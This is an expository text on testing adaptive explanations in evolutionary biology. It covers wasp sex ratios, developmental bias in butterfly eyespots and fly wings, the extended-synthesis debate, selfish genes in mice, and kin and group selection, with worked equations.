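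Suppose n females lay equal numbers of eggs in one patch. Their offspring mate there, the males die, and the mated daughters fly off to lay eggs in other patches. Ordinary mothers produce a fraction y of sons. A mutant who shares a patch with n − 1 ordinary mothers produces a fraction x. Her success per egg is

w = (1 − x) + [x / (x + (n − 1)y)] × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − y)]

The term (1 − x) counts her daughters. The rest of the equation counts the females that her sons mate with, which is her sons' share of the males in the patch multiplied by the number of females there. At the sex ratio that Hamilton called unbeatable, a mutant gains nothing by changing x slightly. Differentiating w with respect to x and then setting x equal to y gives

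−1 − 1/n + (n − 1)(1 − y)/(ny) = 0

which rearranges to

y = (n − 1)/(2n)

Hamilton later adjusted the formula for wasps, in which fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons. Inbreeding then makes a mother more closely related to her daughters than to her sons, and the best fraction of sons becomes (n − 1)(2n − 1)/[n(4n − 1)].

| Females in the patch | Sons, basic formula | Sons, adjusted for wasps |
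|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 21% |
| 10 | 45% | 44% |

When a mother is alone on a patch, her sons compete only with each other for mates, so she needs just enough of them to mate with her daughters. As more females share the patch, her sons face more unrelated rivals, and the best proportion of sons approaches the one half that Fisher predicted.

The case of two mothers shows why a ratio of a quarter sons is stable. If each lays 100 eggs and half are sons, each has 50 daughters and her sons mate with 50 females, so she scores 100 in total. A mutant with 25 sons has 75 daughters, and her sons mate with a third of the 125 females, so she scores about 117. Her neighbour scores 133, but few mothers have such a neighbour while the mutation is rare, so the mutant still beats the population average and her ratio spreads. When all mothers produce 25 sons, each scores 150, and a mutant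 who produces 10 or 50 scores only 137 or 133.

### What the wasps did

*Nasonia vitripennis* is a small wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. The males, which cannot fly, mate close to where they emerge, while the females disperse, so the species fits Hamilton's assumptions well. In 1980 John Werren published data on females that lay in a pupa another wasp has already used. One book later praised the predictions' "incredible precision", while another author saw "a great deal of scatter" in the same data.

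*Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (Orzack and Sober 1994) uses this disagreement as an argument for fixed statistical standards. It describes experiments by Steven Orzack and others on 12 strains of *Nasonia* from the same population, each descended from a single female. The researchers measured the sex ratios that females produced when alone, when using a host that another female had already used, and when laying eggs alongside different numbers of other females.

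Most strains changed their sex ratios in the predicted direction, but the ratios themselves did not fit the theory. For females laying in company, the researchers compared the rank order of the observed sex ratios with the order that theory predicted. No strain's 95% confidence interval for the correlation included even 0.95, although a perfect correlation of 1 requires only that the ratios come in the right order, not that they have the right values. Lone females almost always produce some sons, whereas the formula predicts none. This discrepancy counts little against the theory, because a lone female's daughters would have no mates without those sons, and unmated daughters could produce only sons.

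The differences between strains are harder to reconcile with optimality. If there is one best way to adjust the sex ratio, selection should have removed the others, yet strains from a single population differed significantly in how well they fitted the prediction. Orzack and Sober think something in the wasps' genetics probably prevented the best behaviour from spreading, though this is unproven. They conclude that selection was an important cause of the sex ratios but did not make them optimal.

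Fig wasps gave a similar result. In a chapter of *Adaptationism and Optimality* (2001), Allen Herre, Carlos Machado and Stuart West show that the wasps' sex ratios follow Hamilton's prediction qualitatively but seldom match its numbers. They argue that biologists must test a model's assumptions separately before concluding anything from either the qualitative agreement or the numerical mismatch.

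A female digger wasp (*Sphex ichneumoneus*) either digs a nest or enters one that another female has dug, and makes about a dozen such choices in her six-week life. Jane Brockmann, Dawkins and Alan Grafen modelled the best mixture of the two. In New Hampshire, the observed mixture did not differ significantly from the prediction, and individual females did not differ significantly from each other, but the model failed in Michigan.

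### A test of adaptationism across many traits

Orzack and Sober wanted to use such studies to test empirical adaptationism as a whole. They distinguished three claims about a trait. The first is that selection played some role in its evolution, and the second is that selection was an important cause. The third and strongest is that selection is sufficient to explain the trait and that the trait is the best of the available alternatives. They defined adaptationism as the view that this third claim is true of most traits above the level of molecules.

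A biologist tests a claim of adaptation by building a "censored" model, which includes selection but leaves out drift, mutation, migration and genetic constraints. The trait passes if the model's predictions fit the data, adding the other factors would not improve the fit significantly, and the model fits all individuals equally well. The test checks individuals because a population's average can match the optimum even when no individual does.

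Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of published tests and found only two sets of studies that met these requirements, one on *Nasonia* and one on the digger wasp. Most of the others compared only the general direction of a prediction with a population average. They suggested that 40 or 50 suitable studies might settle the matter, and they would consider adaptationism correct if 45 of 50 traits passed.

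That would be a reasonable standard if the traits were a random sample. Forty-five passes out of 50 would then put the true share between about 78% and 97%, with 95% confidence. But there is no list of all traits to sample from, and biologists tend to study traits that look useful. Orzack and Sober admit that even counting traits is difficult, and they treated the three sex-ratio behaviours of *Nasonia* as one trait because two of them were correlated.

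*Testing Adaptationism* (Brandon and Rausher 2017, a comment first published in 1996) calls both the hypothesis and the test "seriously flawed". Godfrey-Smith agrees with Brandon and Rausher that the test favours selection. If a model that includes only selection fits the data, the test counts this as a success for adaptationism, even if a model that includes only drift would fit just as well. Orzack and Sober say elsewhere in their paper that such ties require more evidence, but their main statement of the test doesn't allow for them. Godfrey-Smith proposes comparing models of similar complexity, so that a selection model has to fit better than its rivals.

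Novick's deeper objection is that selection can explain why a trait beat the available variants, but not why other variants never appeared. A censored model takes the list of variants as given, so a trait can pass the test even if it evolved mainly because development limited that list. Novick argues that treating the trait as fully explained means deciding that competition among variants is the question that matters, which is explanatory adaptationism again. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the outcome, but they still need the list of variants, which biologists usually get by observing the animals.

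### Comparing species

Biologists can test adaptive explanations by comparing species, without calculating an optimum. Timothy Clutton-Brock and Paul Harvey (1977) asked why males are much larger than females in some primates. Males might have evolved larger bodies to fight each other for mates, or the sexes might have diverged in size so that they could use different foods. Their comparison supported the explanation based on competition for mates.

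Mayr's favourite example is Robert Traub's work on fleas. Unrelated fleas that live on the same kind of mammal or bird have often evolved similar bristles and spines, which suit the host's hair or feathers. The match is so close that Traub could glance at a newly discovered flea and correctly describe some features of its host. Such convergence is strong evidence for selection, because the fleas resemble others with the same way of life more than they resemble their relatives.

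Such comparisons can count the same event many times. Joseph Felsenstein pointed out in 1985 that related species are not independent pieces of evidence. If 20 species descend from a large, bold ancestor and another 20 from a small, timid one, a graph of all 40 will show a strong correlation between size and boldness, although the two traits may have changed together only once, by coincidence. Felsenstein proposed comparing the changes on separate branches of the family tree instead.

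That corrects the counting, but other problems remain. *What Does the Comparative Method Reveal About Adaptation?* (1994) questions whether comparative data can distinguish selection on a trait from drift, selection on something linked to it, or differences in the environment. For example, if boldness were a byproduct of size, it would change with size on every branch of the tree.

### Tests on DNA

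Genes can carry traces of past selection. In 1991 John McDonald and Martin Kreitman introduced a widely used test for such traces and applied it to *Adh*, a gene that helps fruit flies break down alcohol. Some mutations change a gene's protein, while silent mutations do not. If mutations are either neutral or so harmful that they soon disappear, the ratio of protein changes to silent changes should be about the same between species as within them.

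| | Protein changes | Silent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed differences between species | 7 | 17 |
| Variation within species | 2 | 42 |

Within species there was one protein change for every 21 silent ones. At that rate, the 17 silent differences between species should come with about 0.8 protein changes, but there were seven. Selection probably drove most of the extra six. Slightly harmful mutations add to variation within a species but rarely become fixed, so they can distort the test's result, particularly in populations that have changed size.

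Other methods look for a burst of protein changes on one branch of a family tree, and some have produced many false positives. When Jianzhi Zhang (2004) simulated genes that evolved without selection for new variants, an early version of the popular branch-site test detected such selection in 20–70% of cases. Its designers then improved it, but Aarti Venkat, Matthew Hahn and Joseph Thornton reported in 2018 that mutations that alter neighbouring DNA letters at the same time can still cause false positives. In simulations without selection but with realistic rates of these mutations, the test gave positive results about as often as it did on real genes from mammals and flies.

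A test with a 5% false-positive rate would wrongly pick out about 1,000 genes in a genome of 20,000 if selection had favoured changes in none of them. A correct result also doesn't show why a change was beneficial. It may establish that selection favoured changes in a gene active in the brain, for example, but not whether the benefit came from fear, learning or resistance to a virus.

### When the answer is "nothing"

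The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd objects to starting with the question "What is it for?" because only a function can answer it. A researcher who finds no function seems to have failed, and will probably keep looking. Mayr does allow researchers to conclude that a feature is a byproduct, but only after every attempt to find a function has failed, and nobody can be sure of having tried everything.

Lloyd proposes to ask instead which evolutionary factors account for a trait's form and distribution. Researchers can then treat the claim that a trait is a byproduct as a hypothesis with its own evidence, and test it alongside adaptive hypotheses. Men's nipples are an easy example of a byproduct, because male and female embryos begin with the same body plan and selection favours nipples in women. Symons argued in 1979 that the female orgasm is similarly a byproduct of selection on orgasm in men.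 In a 2005 book, Lloyd examined 21 explanations of the female orgasm, 20 of which treated it as an adaptation. She argued that supporters of the adaptive explanations had neglected evidence that many women seldom reach orgasm through intercourse. This evidence counts against explanations that treat orgasm as a reward for intercourse.

Biologists still disagree about that case, and a defender of Mayr could say that looking for a function first does little harm as long as the search can fail. It did fail in the work on *Nasonia*, where researchers started with an adaptive model, found that its numbers were wrong, and learned that selection was not the only influence. Lloyd's question would have helped more in the bluebird studies, which had no way to show that the proposed function was wrong, because asking it makes a rival explanation such as habituation part of the study from the start.

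### When adaptive predictions have worked

One impressive adaptive prediction concerned a mammal whose social life was almost unknown. In the mid-1970s the biologist Richard Alexander gave lectures on whether a mammal could evolve colonies like those of termites, in which most members work and do not breed. He reasoned that such a mammal would need a safe nest that could grow with the colony and plenty of food nearby, and that it would probably live in burrows in hard tropical soil and eat large tubers. An audience member told him that this described the naked mole-rat of East Africa well. Jennifer Jarvis, who was studying captive naked mole-rats, reported in 1981 that only one female in a colony breeds.

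Alexander worked out the conditions that would favour such colonies, but he did not claim that every mammal in those conditions would form them. The silvery mole-rat also burrows and feeds on tubers but lives alone.

The sex ratio was a favourable case because a mother wasp can produce almost any mixture of sons and daughters by choosing which eggs to fertilise, and because biologists can calculate the reproductive success of each mixture by counting mates and offspring. They also knew how the wasps mate in the wild, but they still predicted the direction of change much better than its size. Traub's fleas were reliable evidence because many separate lineages had faced the same problem. The digger wasp model failed in another population of the same species, so a model that succeeds in one population may not apply to others.

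Some predictions about drives meet similar conditions. A biologist can expect lizards to be warier where predators are common, because wariness varies, its benefits and drawbacks are fairly clear, and there are many islands to compare.

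## How development limits and directs what selection can produce

A mother wasp can lay almost any mixture of sons and daughters, but most traits do not vary so freely. Selection can spread a variant only if development produces it in some individuals. Dawkins expected development to supply most of the variants selection could use, while Gould and Lewontin expected it to allow only a few paths of change. Biologists have since measured which variants development produces and bred animals to see which changes selection can make.

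### Limits and biases

A developmental constraint is a limit or bias on which variants an organism's development can produce. An absolute limit means that no mutation produces a certain variant, while a bias means that mutations produce it less often than they produce others.

Centipedes may show how development limits what selection can produce. In one group of more than 1,000 species, every species has an odd number of leg-bearing segments. In *Does evolutionary theory need a rethink?* (2014), a debate between two groups of biologists, Kevin Laland and colleagues attribute this to the way the segments form. An even number might suit some of these species better, but selection cannot favour it if no centipede ever has one.

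A bias can affect evolution even when the rare variant is the better one. Suppose that mutation A and mutation B are both helpful, that each arises at a rate μ, and that each has an advantage s. By Kimura's formula, a helpful mutation in a large population has a chance of about 2s of becoming fixed. If successful mutations are rare, the chance that A succeeds before B is therefore

μ(A)s(A) / [μ(A)s(A) + μ(B)s(B)]

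If mutation B is twice as advantageous as mutation A but arises a hundredth as often, A will spread first 98% of the time. B may still arise later and replace A, and in a population so large that it always contains both mutations, B will usually outcompete A from the start. More time or a larger population can therefore overcome a bias in how often variants arise, but neither can supply a variant that development cannot produce.

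Braendle, Baer and Félix (2010), in *Bias and Evolution of the Mutationally Accessible Phenotypic Space*, measured such a bias in two species of nematode worm. They examined the cells that form the vulva, the organ through which the worm lays eggs, in 200 lines that had accumulated mutations for about 250 generations with very little selection. They distinguished 13 kinds of departure from the normal pattern. Some were common, and others were very rare or never appeared. The features that mutation altered most easily also tend to differ between wild worms.

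That match suggests that the bias has influenced evolution, but selection could also have contributed. Much of the variation between species is in cells that are next to the vulva but do not normally form part of it, so changes there probably do little harm. The bias also depended on the worms' genes, so it can itself evolve.

Calling something a bias implies a comparison with what unbiased development would produce, and *The logic of monsters* points out that nobody knows what that is. Researchers can avoid the problem by applying the same selection to two traits that develop differently and comparing the results.

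### Butterfly eyespots

The butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* has rows of eyespots near the edges of its wings, each with a white centre inside rings of black and gold. *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters* (Allen, Beldade and colleagues, 2008) compared an experiment on the eyespots' colour (the proportions of black and gold) with an earlier one on their size.

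Both experiments followed a similar design. The researchers chose two eyespots on the same wing and bred from the females in which these were most extreme. In some lines they selected for the same change in both eyespots, such as two large or two golden ones, and in others for opposite changes, such as one large and one small. Each line lasted 10 generations, with about 40 females selected in each, and every kind of selection had two replicate lines.

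At the start, eyespot size and colour looked about equally hard to change in opposite directions in the two eyespots. The correlation between the two eyespots was 0.52 for size and 0.42 for colour. The equation for correlated response would therefore predict some difficulty with both traits, but it gives no obvious reason to expect selection to succeed completely with size and fail almost completely with colour. The table gives the response per unit of selection, averaged over both eyespots and all the relevant lines.

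| | Same change in both eyespots | Opposite changes |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Colour | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Selection for opposite eyespot sizes soon produced combinations of large and small eyespots that no butterfly in the starting population had, but selection for opposite colours produced no new combinations.

Allen and colleagues attribute the contrast to how eyespots form. Cells at the centre of each eyespot release a chemical signal, and a stronger signal makes a larger eyespot. Each centre is under partly separate genetic control, so one signal can change without the others. The colours depend on how much signal it takes to turn the surrounding tissue black or gold, and this threshold appears to be the same across a large part of the wing.

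They tested the idea by piercing the wings of developing butterflies where no eyespot normally grows, which makes one form there. The extra eyespot was more golden in lines selected for gold than in lines selected for black, so selection on two eyespots had also changed the tissue elsewhere. The pattern also fits related species, in which eyespots on the same wing often differ in size but hardly at all in colour.

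The experiments don't prove that this difference in development was the cause. The estimated genetic correlation for colour, 0.68, has a standard error of 0.15, so the true correlation may have been higher from the start. Past selection may have affected the two traits differently, or the population may have had rare mutations for size but not for colour. Ten generations are also too few to show that a change is impossible.

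Some biologists took the result for size as evidence that selection mattered and development did not. *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* argues against this reading because development produced the new sizes just as it produced the old ones. The result shows that development supplied the variation selection needed in this case, which nobody could have known without testing it.

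Animals' dispositions can also change quickly under selection. John DeFries and colleagues bred some lines of mice for high activity and others for low activity in a brightly lit open box, where fearful mice tend to stay still. After 30 generations, the active lines moved roughly thirty times as much as the inactive lines. Development in mice evidently produces plenty of variation in this kind of fear.

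It is less clear which dispositions can change separately. Niels Dingemanse and colleagues (2007) compared 12 populations of stickleback and found that aggressive fish also tended to be active and exploratory in populations that lived with predatory fish. These traits were much less closely linked in populations that did not. Some of this difference may reflect the fish's experience rather than evolution. Still, if selection has made a population more cautious in one respect, a biologist cannot assume that it has become more cautious in others.

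### Fly wings

The eyespot experiments cover a few years. Houle, Bolstad and colleagues (2017), in *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution*, asked whether the variation that development produces also predicts change over much longer periods. They recorded the positions of 12 points where veins meet on more than 50,000 wings from fruit flies and their relatives. For each of many possible changes in wing shape, they compared how much variation new mutations produce within one species with how far species have diverged.

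Differences in the amount of mutational variation accounted for 92% of the differences in divergence (both on logarithmic scales). Rohner and Berger (2025), in *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*, extended the comparison to more than 900 species and 185 million years of evolution, and still found a correlation of 0.89. They found a similar relationship using differences between the left and right wings of individual flies. Both wings have the same genes and grow in the same environment, so these differences come from accidents of development.

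Fruit-fly wings have evolved far too slowly for limits on mutation to explain why they changed only in certain directions. Mutation produces as much variation in 187 generations as evolution added between species in a million years, or about ten million generations. Breeders can also change the shape of a fly's wing more in a few dozen generations than a million years of evolution typically did. Something prevented most of the available variation from leading to lasting change.

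Researchers have proposed at least three explanations:

1. Most mutations that change wing shape also do harm elsewhere in the body, so selection removes them.
2. Selection has shaped development over millions of years, so that mutations mostly produce the kinds of change that selection has tended to favour.
3. Selection acts mainly on wing size, and wing shape changes as a byproduct.

Harmful side effects can be the explanation only if useful mutations follow the same pattern as harmful ones, which Houle and colleagues think is implausible. Rohner and Berger looked for these side effects in 71 genetic lines of a small dung-feeding fly. They detected no relationship between wing shape and lifespan, survival of the young or three other measures related to fitness, although their experiment could have missed subtle effects.

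Rohner and Berger prefer the idea that selection shaped development. Wing shape changes with wing size in a similar way across many flies, perhaps because larger wings need different proportions to work well. These changes are also among those that development produces most readily. However, the match between variation and evolution remained strong after Rohner and Berger removed the effect of size, and theorists disagree about whether selection can reshape the effects of mutations in this way.

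*Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* (Cai, 2026) simulated populations in which selection acted only on wing size. The match still appeared, because each mutation that changed size also changed shape, and selection against unsuitable sizes removed many of these mutations. Real flies provide some independent support. For a given supply of mutations, wing size has only about a fifth as much genetic variation as a typical aspect of wing shape, as expected if selection removes variation in size.

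In Cai's simulations, selection on size slowed the evolution of shape about a hundredfold, but real wings have evolved about ten thousand times more slowly than they would have by chance alone. Stronger selection would slow it further, but nobody knows whether selection on size in nature is that strong. The match also appeared when Cai simulated selection on an aspect of shape instead of size, so we cannot tell from the match alone what selection favoured.

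Selection plays a large part in all three explanations, and in the third the direction in which wing shape evolves depends mainly on development. Without knowing which explanation is right, someone who had measured mutations in one species could have predicted fairly well which aspects of wing shape differ most across hundreds of others, which they could not have done knowing only that flies undergo selection.

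### What offspring inherit

Biologists who study constraints usually accept that genes are what parents pass on, and ask what development does with them. Developmental systems theory, which Susan Oyama developed in the 1980s, rejects this division between inheritance and development. The textbook definition of evolution as a change in gene frequency rests on two claims, that selection needs heritable differences and that heredity is genetic. In *The Developmental Systems Perspective*, Griffiths and Gray accept the first claim but reject the second.

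On their view, an organism inherits everything it needs for development that reliably recurs in each generation. This includes genes, chemical marks on the DNA, the contents of the egg, nests, parental care and the habitat. They accept that genes do different things from a nest or a mother's care, but they deny that genes have a privileged causal role, or that genes contain the plan of the organism and everything else is just material for carrying it out. They hold that the whole life cycle reproduces, and that the copying of genes is one part of that.

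How fearful a rat becomes depends partly on how its mother treats it. Some mothers lick and groom their pups much more than others do, and the pups of these mothers grow up less fearful. In 1999 Darlene Francis, Michael Meaney and colleagues reported that pups born to mothers that licked little, but raised by mothers that licked a lot, also became less fearful. The female pups then licked their own young a lot, so the difference could pass to another generation without any difference in genes.

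This weakens any forecast that starts from replicators alone, such as the gene's-eye argument for survival drives. A gene has a given effect on behaviour only in combination with the rest of the developmental system. Sea turtles that crawl towards street lamps have the same genes as those that reach the sea. In developmental systems theory, a dark beach is part of what turtles inherit, and the ones that crawl towards the lamps no longer inherit it. Knowing that a gene has been copied for a million generations is not enough to predict what an animal carrying it will do unless the other developmental conditions have stayed the same.

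The theory changes much less for wild animals in their usual surroundings. A life cycle recurs only if each generation survives long enough to start the next, so the argument for survival drives could be restated with life cycles in place of genes. The restated argument still applies only where copying depends on a body that has to protect itself.

### Why genes still matter most for adaptation

Defenders of the standard view can accept that genes do nothing on their own. They reply that selection depends on differences that last and accumulate, and that most of these are genetic. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry distinguished limited heredity, which allows only a few alternative states, from unlimited heredity, which allows indefinitely many. A stretch of 100 DNA letters has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁶⁰. Cells copy DNA so accurately that a useful change can persist for thousands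 of generations while others are added to it.

A rat mother may lick her pups more or less, but later generations could add little to this, and a single change of foster mother can undo it. Gregory Wray, Hopi Hoekstra and colleagues, who argue the other side of the 2014 debate, add that they know of no new trait with a purely epigenetic basis, meaning one that depends on chemical changes to DNA but not on its sequence. By contrast, biologists have documented in detail the genetic basis of many adaptations, such as antibiotic resistance in bacteria.

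This reply is strong for complex adaptations. Human culture is the clearest exception, since people have improved tools and techniques over many generations without needing new genes. But even if genes carry nearly all the variation that selection accumulates, predicting what an organism will do still requires knowing how those genes affect its development, and under what conditions, so the reply does not restore the forecast based on replicators.

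### Niche construction

Organisms also change the environments that select them, which biologists call niche construction. Termites build mounds that control temperature and humidity, and beavers flood valleys. Laland and colleagues argue that niche construction differs from environmental changes such as volcanic eruptions, which happen regardless of what animals do. Termites build the same kind of mound generation after generation, and their descendants adapt to living in it. In this sense, organisms help direct their own evolution.

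Wray and colleagues agree that such feedback is important but deny that anyone has neglected it. Darwin's last book, published in 1881, was about earthworms, which live in soil that they have altered. Both sides can also cite the spread of mutations that let human adults digest the sugar in milk, which most adult mammals cannot do. The mutations spread after people began to keep cattle, which makes this a case of niche construction, but it is also a textbook case of selection on a gene.

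Behaviour can weaken the selection that produced it, which makes drives harder to predict. An animal that digs a deep burrow may face fewer predators, so its descendants may gain less from being watchful. A forecast that treats the dangers of the environment as fixed omits this effect.

### The argument over an extended synthesis

The modern synthesis of the 1930s and 1940s combined natural selection with genetics. Laland and colleagues want an extended evolutionary synthesis that treats four further processes as causes of evolution: developmental bias, niche construction, inheritance beyond genes, and plasticity (an organism's ability to develop differently in different environments). Wray and colleagues study the same processes but regard them as additions to the basic theory. They think these processes can alter evolution in some circumstances but are not essential to it.

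Much of the dispute is about emphasis, but the two views do lead to some different expectations.

| | Extended synthesis | Standard theory |
|---|---|---|
| Similar forms in separate lineages | Development readily produces the same few forms, and selection works among them | Similar environments favour similar variants |
| Origin of new traits | The environment often induces a trait first, and genes that stabilise it spread later | Genetic differences usually come first |
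| Environments that organisms make | They cause steadier selection than other environments | Existing models of feedback are enough |
| Inheritance beyond genes | It often affects the course of adaptation | It rarely produces lasting adaptation without genetic change |

Cichlid fish in Lake Malawi and Lake Tanganyika illustrate the disagreement over why similar forms evolve repeatedly. The species in each lake are more closely related to each other than to those in the other lake, yet both lakes have fish with fleshy lips, protruding foreheads, or short, strong jaws. Selection alone could explain these parallels, because the lakes offer similar kinds of food and selection can favour the same solution repeatedly, as it did in Traub's fleas. Laland and colleagues therefore go too far in thinking that so many parallels would be an extraordinary coincidence without developmental bias. A better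 test would be to measure which forms arise most often by mutation, as Braendle and colleagues did with worms, and see whether these are the forms that recur.

The evidence on the origin of new traits is thin. Diet can induce distinct body shapes in fish such as Arctic char, and these may be an early stage in the formation of new species. But Wray and colleagues point out that biologists have documented few cases outside the laboratory in which a trait first induced by the environment later came under genetic control, which they say may be because few people have looked.

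A direct test supported the claim about environments that organisms make. Andrew Clark, Laland and colleagues (2020) compared more than a thousand published measurements of selection. Selection was weaker, and varied less from year to year, when it came from things that organisms build or choose, such as nests and burrows. Standard evolutionary theory could have led to the same prediction, though, since a nest that keeps the temperature steady should also make selection by temperature vary less.

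In *More on how and why*, Laland and other supporters of an extended synthesis acknowledged that the various calls for change resembled "a disorganized protest movement" more than an alternative government. By 2014 Laland's group thought this was no longer true, but critics continued to ask for predictions that existing theory could not make.

Lewens (2019), in *The Extended Evolutionary Synthesis*, helped explain why the argument is so hard to settle. New data can answer its empirical questions, such as how common epigenetic inheritance is, but not its historical questions about what earlier biologists believed or its conceptual questions about what counts as a cause.

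The argument was still unresolved in 2026, and part of it was now about mathematical models. Rama (2026), in *The problem of models*, reviews two decades of work in which researchers have built plasticity, niche construction and non-genetic inheritance into models of evolving populations. Biologists disagree about what this work shows, and Rama does not take a side. Some conclude that standard models were adequate all along, or that extending them is a normal part of how the field develops. Others think the models work only with assumptions taken from the extended synthesis, or that some processes require changes to the mathematics itself.

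Another recent review, *From natural theology to the extended synthesis*, is sympathetic to the extended synthesis but concedes that few of its ideas have led to models that predict as well as those of the modern synthesis. The review suggests that it may still be closer to a research programme than a settled theory.

The outcome of this debate matters less for predicting drives than its intensity suggests. Wray and colleagues accept that development can influence which traits are available to selection, and say only that there is too little evidence to judge how much this affects adaptation. On either view, a biologist who wants to predict how fearful a species could become, or whether its fear could evolve separately from its aggression, would have to study how those dispositions vary and develop in that species or its close relatives.

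## Selection on genes, individuals and groups at once

Anyone predicting survival drives also has to specify whose survival selection favours. The genes that cause ageing shorten an animal's life but increase the number of its offspring. Other traits spread even though their carriers leave fewer offspring, because the traits help a stretch of DNA get copied, or help the carriers' relatives or group. Multilevel selection acts on genes, individuals and groups at once, sometimes in opposite directions.

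### A gene that harms the mice that carry it

Parents normally pass each of their two copies of a chromosome to about half of their offspring. Male house mice pass on the t-haplotype, a block of linked genes on chromosome 17, much more often. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element in a Wild House Mouse Population* (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011) describes the mechanism. A male with one copy makes equal numbers of sperm with and without it, but the t-haplotype produces the equivalent of a poison, which impairs the tails of sperm, and an antidote that protects only the sperm that carry it. He therefore passes it to about 90% of his offspring, and sometimes to as many as 99%. Females pass it to half of theirs.

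Most versions of the t-haplotype also contain a mutation that kills any embryo with two copies. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports that when both parents carry the t-haplotype, the average litter falls from about seven pups to four. Earlier studies found that carrier males were about 20% less fertile than other males, but this study found no such effect when each female mated with a single male.

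If the 20% figure is right and an ordinary male leaves 100 offspring, a carrier leaves 80, of which 72 inherit the t-haplotype. An ordinary male would pass a given chromosome to only 50. In females, the t-haplotype has no advantage or disadvantage while it is rare. Averaged over both sexes, it becomes about 22% more common each generation, even though male carriers leave a fifth fewer offspring.

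As the t-haplotype spreads, carriers mate with each other more often and more embryos die. If carrier males are fully fertile and pass the haplotype to 90% of their offspring, it should stop spreading when two-thirds of adults have one copy. At that point it is in a third of eggs and 60% of sperm, so a fifth of all embryos inherit two copies and die. Two-thirds of the survivors have one copy, the same proportion as in their parents' generation. Selection has brought the population to this state even though it benefits no mouse.

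Wild populations contain far fewer carriers than this, usually between 10% and 30%. Manser and colleagues followed mice in a barn near Zurich and found that the t-haplotype became rarer over five and a half years, even though females with one copy lived longer than other females. They suggest this happened because females often mate with several males. The t-haplotype disables many of a male carrier's sperm, so he does badly when they compete with another male's. Simulations showed that this could account for the decline if his remaining sperm were also weaker competitors. Someone who measured only female survival would have predicted that the t-haplotype would spread.

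Biologists used to treat such genes as curiosities. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, argue that biologists underestimated how common they are, because they are easy to miss. Once every animal in a population carries one, no other version remains for it to displace, so its effect no longer shows. Other genes may also suppress it. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a gene on the X chromosome damages sperm that carry a Y, so that over 80% of a male's offspring are daughters. A gene on another chromosome usually suppresses this effect.

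Most genes have no such advantage and can spread only when the bodies that carry them reproduce, which is a premise of the gene's-eye argument for survival drives. But relatives also carry copies of the same genes.

### Workers that do not breed

In ants, termites and some bees and wasps, workers give up their own reproduction to help others reproduce. Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it reduces the actor's own reproduction and increases someone else's, whatever the motive. W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 how selection can favour it. According to Hamilton's rule, an altruistic trait spreads if

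rb − c > 0

where c is the number of offspring the altruist gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and r is how closely the two are related. In a passage that Wild and West (2026) quote in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Hamilton gives r as one for clones, a half for full siblings, a quarter for half-siblings and an eighth for cousins.

If an animal gives up two offspring so that a full sibling can have five more, rb − c is 0.5 × 5 − 2 = 0.5, so selection favours the sacrifice. For a half-sibling it is 0.25 × 5 − 2 = −0.75, so selection opposes it. Termite workers help their parents to breed. If the parents mate only with each other, a worker is as closely related to its siblings as to its own offspring, so it passes on more copies of its genes by helping if this adds more siblings than the number of offspring it could have raised.

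A gene for sterility can spread in this way only if some of its carriers remain fertile. Honeybee queens and workers can have the same genes but develop differently because they are fed different food as larvae. The queen may live for several years, while a worker that stings a mammal to defend the nest usually dies from losing her sting.

Calculating inclusive fitness, the quantity behind Hamilton's rule, is harder than the rule suggests, because each offspring should count only once. If a helper gets credit for the extra young that its help makes possible, the parent cannot count them too. Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions argued that this leads to absurd results. They imagined a species in which one member of each pair breeds, the other must help, and a successful pair has two young. If the breeder may not count young that depend on help, an animal choosing its role scores 0 for breeding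 and 2r for helping, so it should always prefer to help a relative. Wild and West reply that Hamilton excluded only the effects of unusual neighbours, not help that any breeder would receive. On that reading, breeding scores 2 and helping 2r, so the animal should breed unless its partner is a clone, when both roles score the same.

### The Price equation

George Price published a more general description of selection in 1970. In the form given by Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, the change in the average value of a trait over one generation is

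Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, and w is its fitness relative to the population average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection and is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. Δz is the difference in z between a parent and its offspring. E(wΔz) averages this difference over all parents, giving more weight to those with more offspring, and is zero if offspring always match their parents.

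If the population consists of separate groups, the covariance has two parts:

Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z) within each group]

W is the average relative fitness of a group's members, and Z is their average value for the trait. Cov(W, Z) is positive if groups with more of the trait produce more offspring per member. The other part compares members within each group and averages the result over the groups.

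In a simple example, two groups have 100 individuals each, one with 80 altruists and the other with 20. If p is the share of altruists in a group, each non-altruist has 1 + 2p offspring, and each altruist has 0.3 fewer because they help others. Offspring have the same trait as their parents, so the transmission term in the Price equation, E(wΔz), is zero.

| | Mostly altruistic group | Mostly selfish group | Both groups |
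|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Offspring per altruist | 2.3 | 1.1 | 2.06 |
| Offspring per non-altruist | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.64 |
| Total offspring | 236 | 134 | 370 |
| Altruists among the offspring | 78% | 16% | 56% |

Altruists become rarer within each group but more common overall, because the mostly altruistic group produces nearly two-thirds of the next generation. In the equation, let z be 1 for an altruist and 0 for anyone else. The between-group part is then +0.083 and the within-group part is −0.026. Their sum, 0.057, is the rise in the altruists' share from 50% to about 56%.

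The result depends on how unevenly the altruists are distributed. If the groups started with 60 and 40 altruists instead of 80 and 20, altruists would fall from 50% to 47% overall. The increase in the original example also can't last if the groups remain separate, because altruists always have fewer offspring than their neighbours and would eventually become rare in both groups. Kramer and Meunier (2016), in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, describe models in which groups periodically mix and re-form, which can prevent this. Altruists must still end up mostly with other altruists, for example because relatives stay close together.

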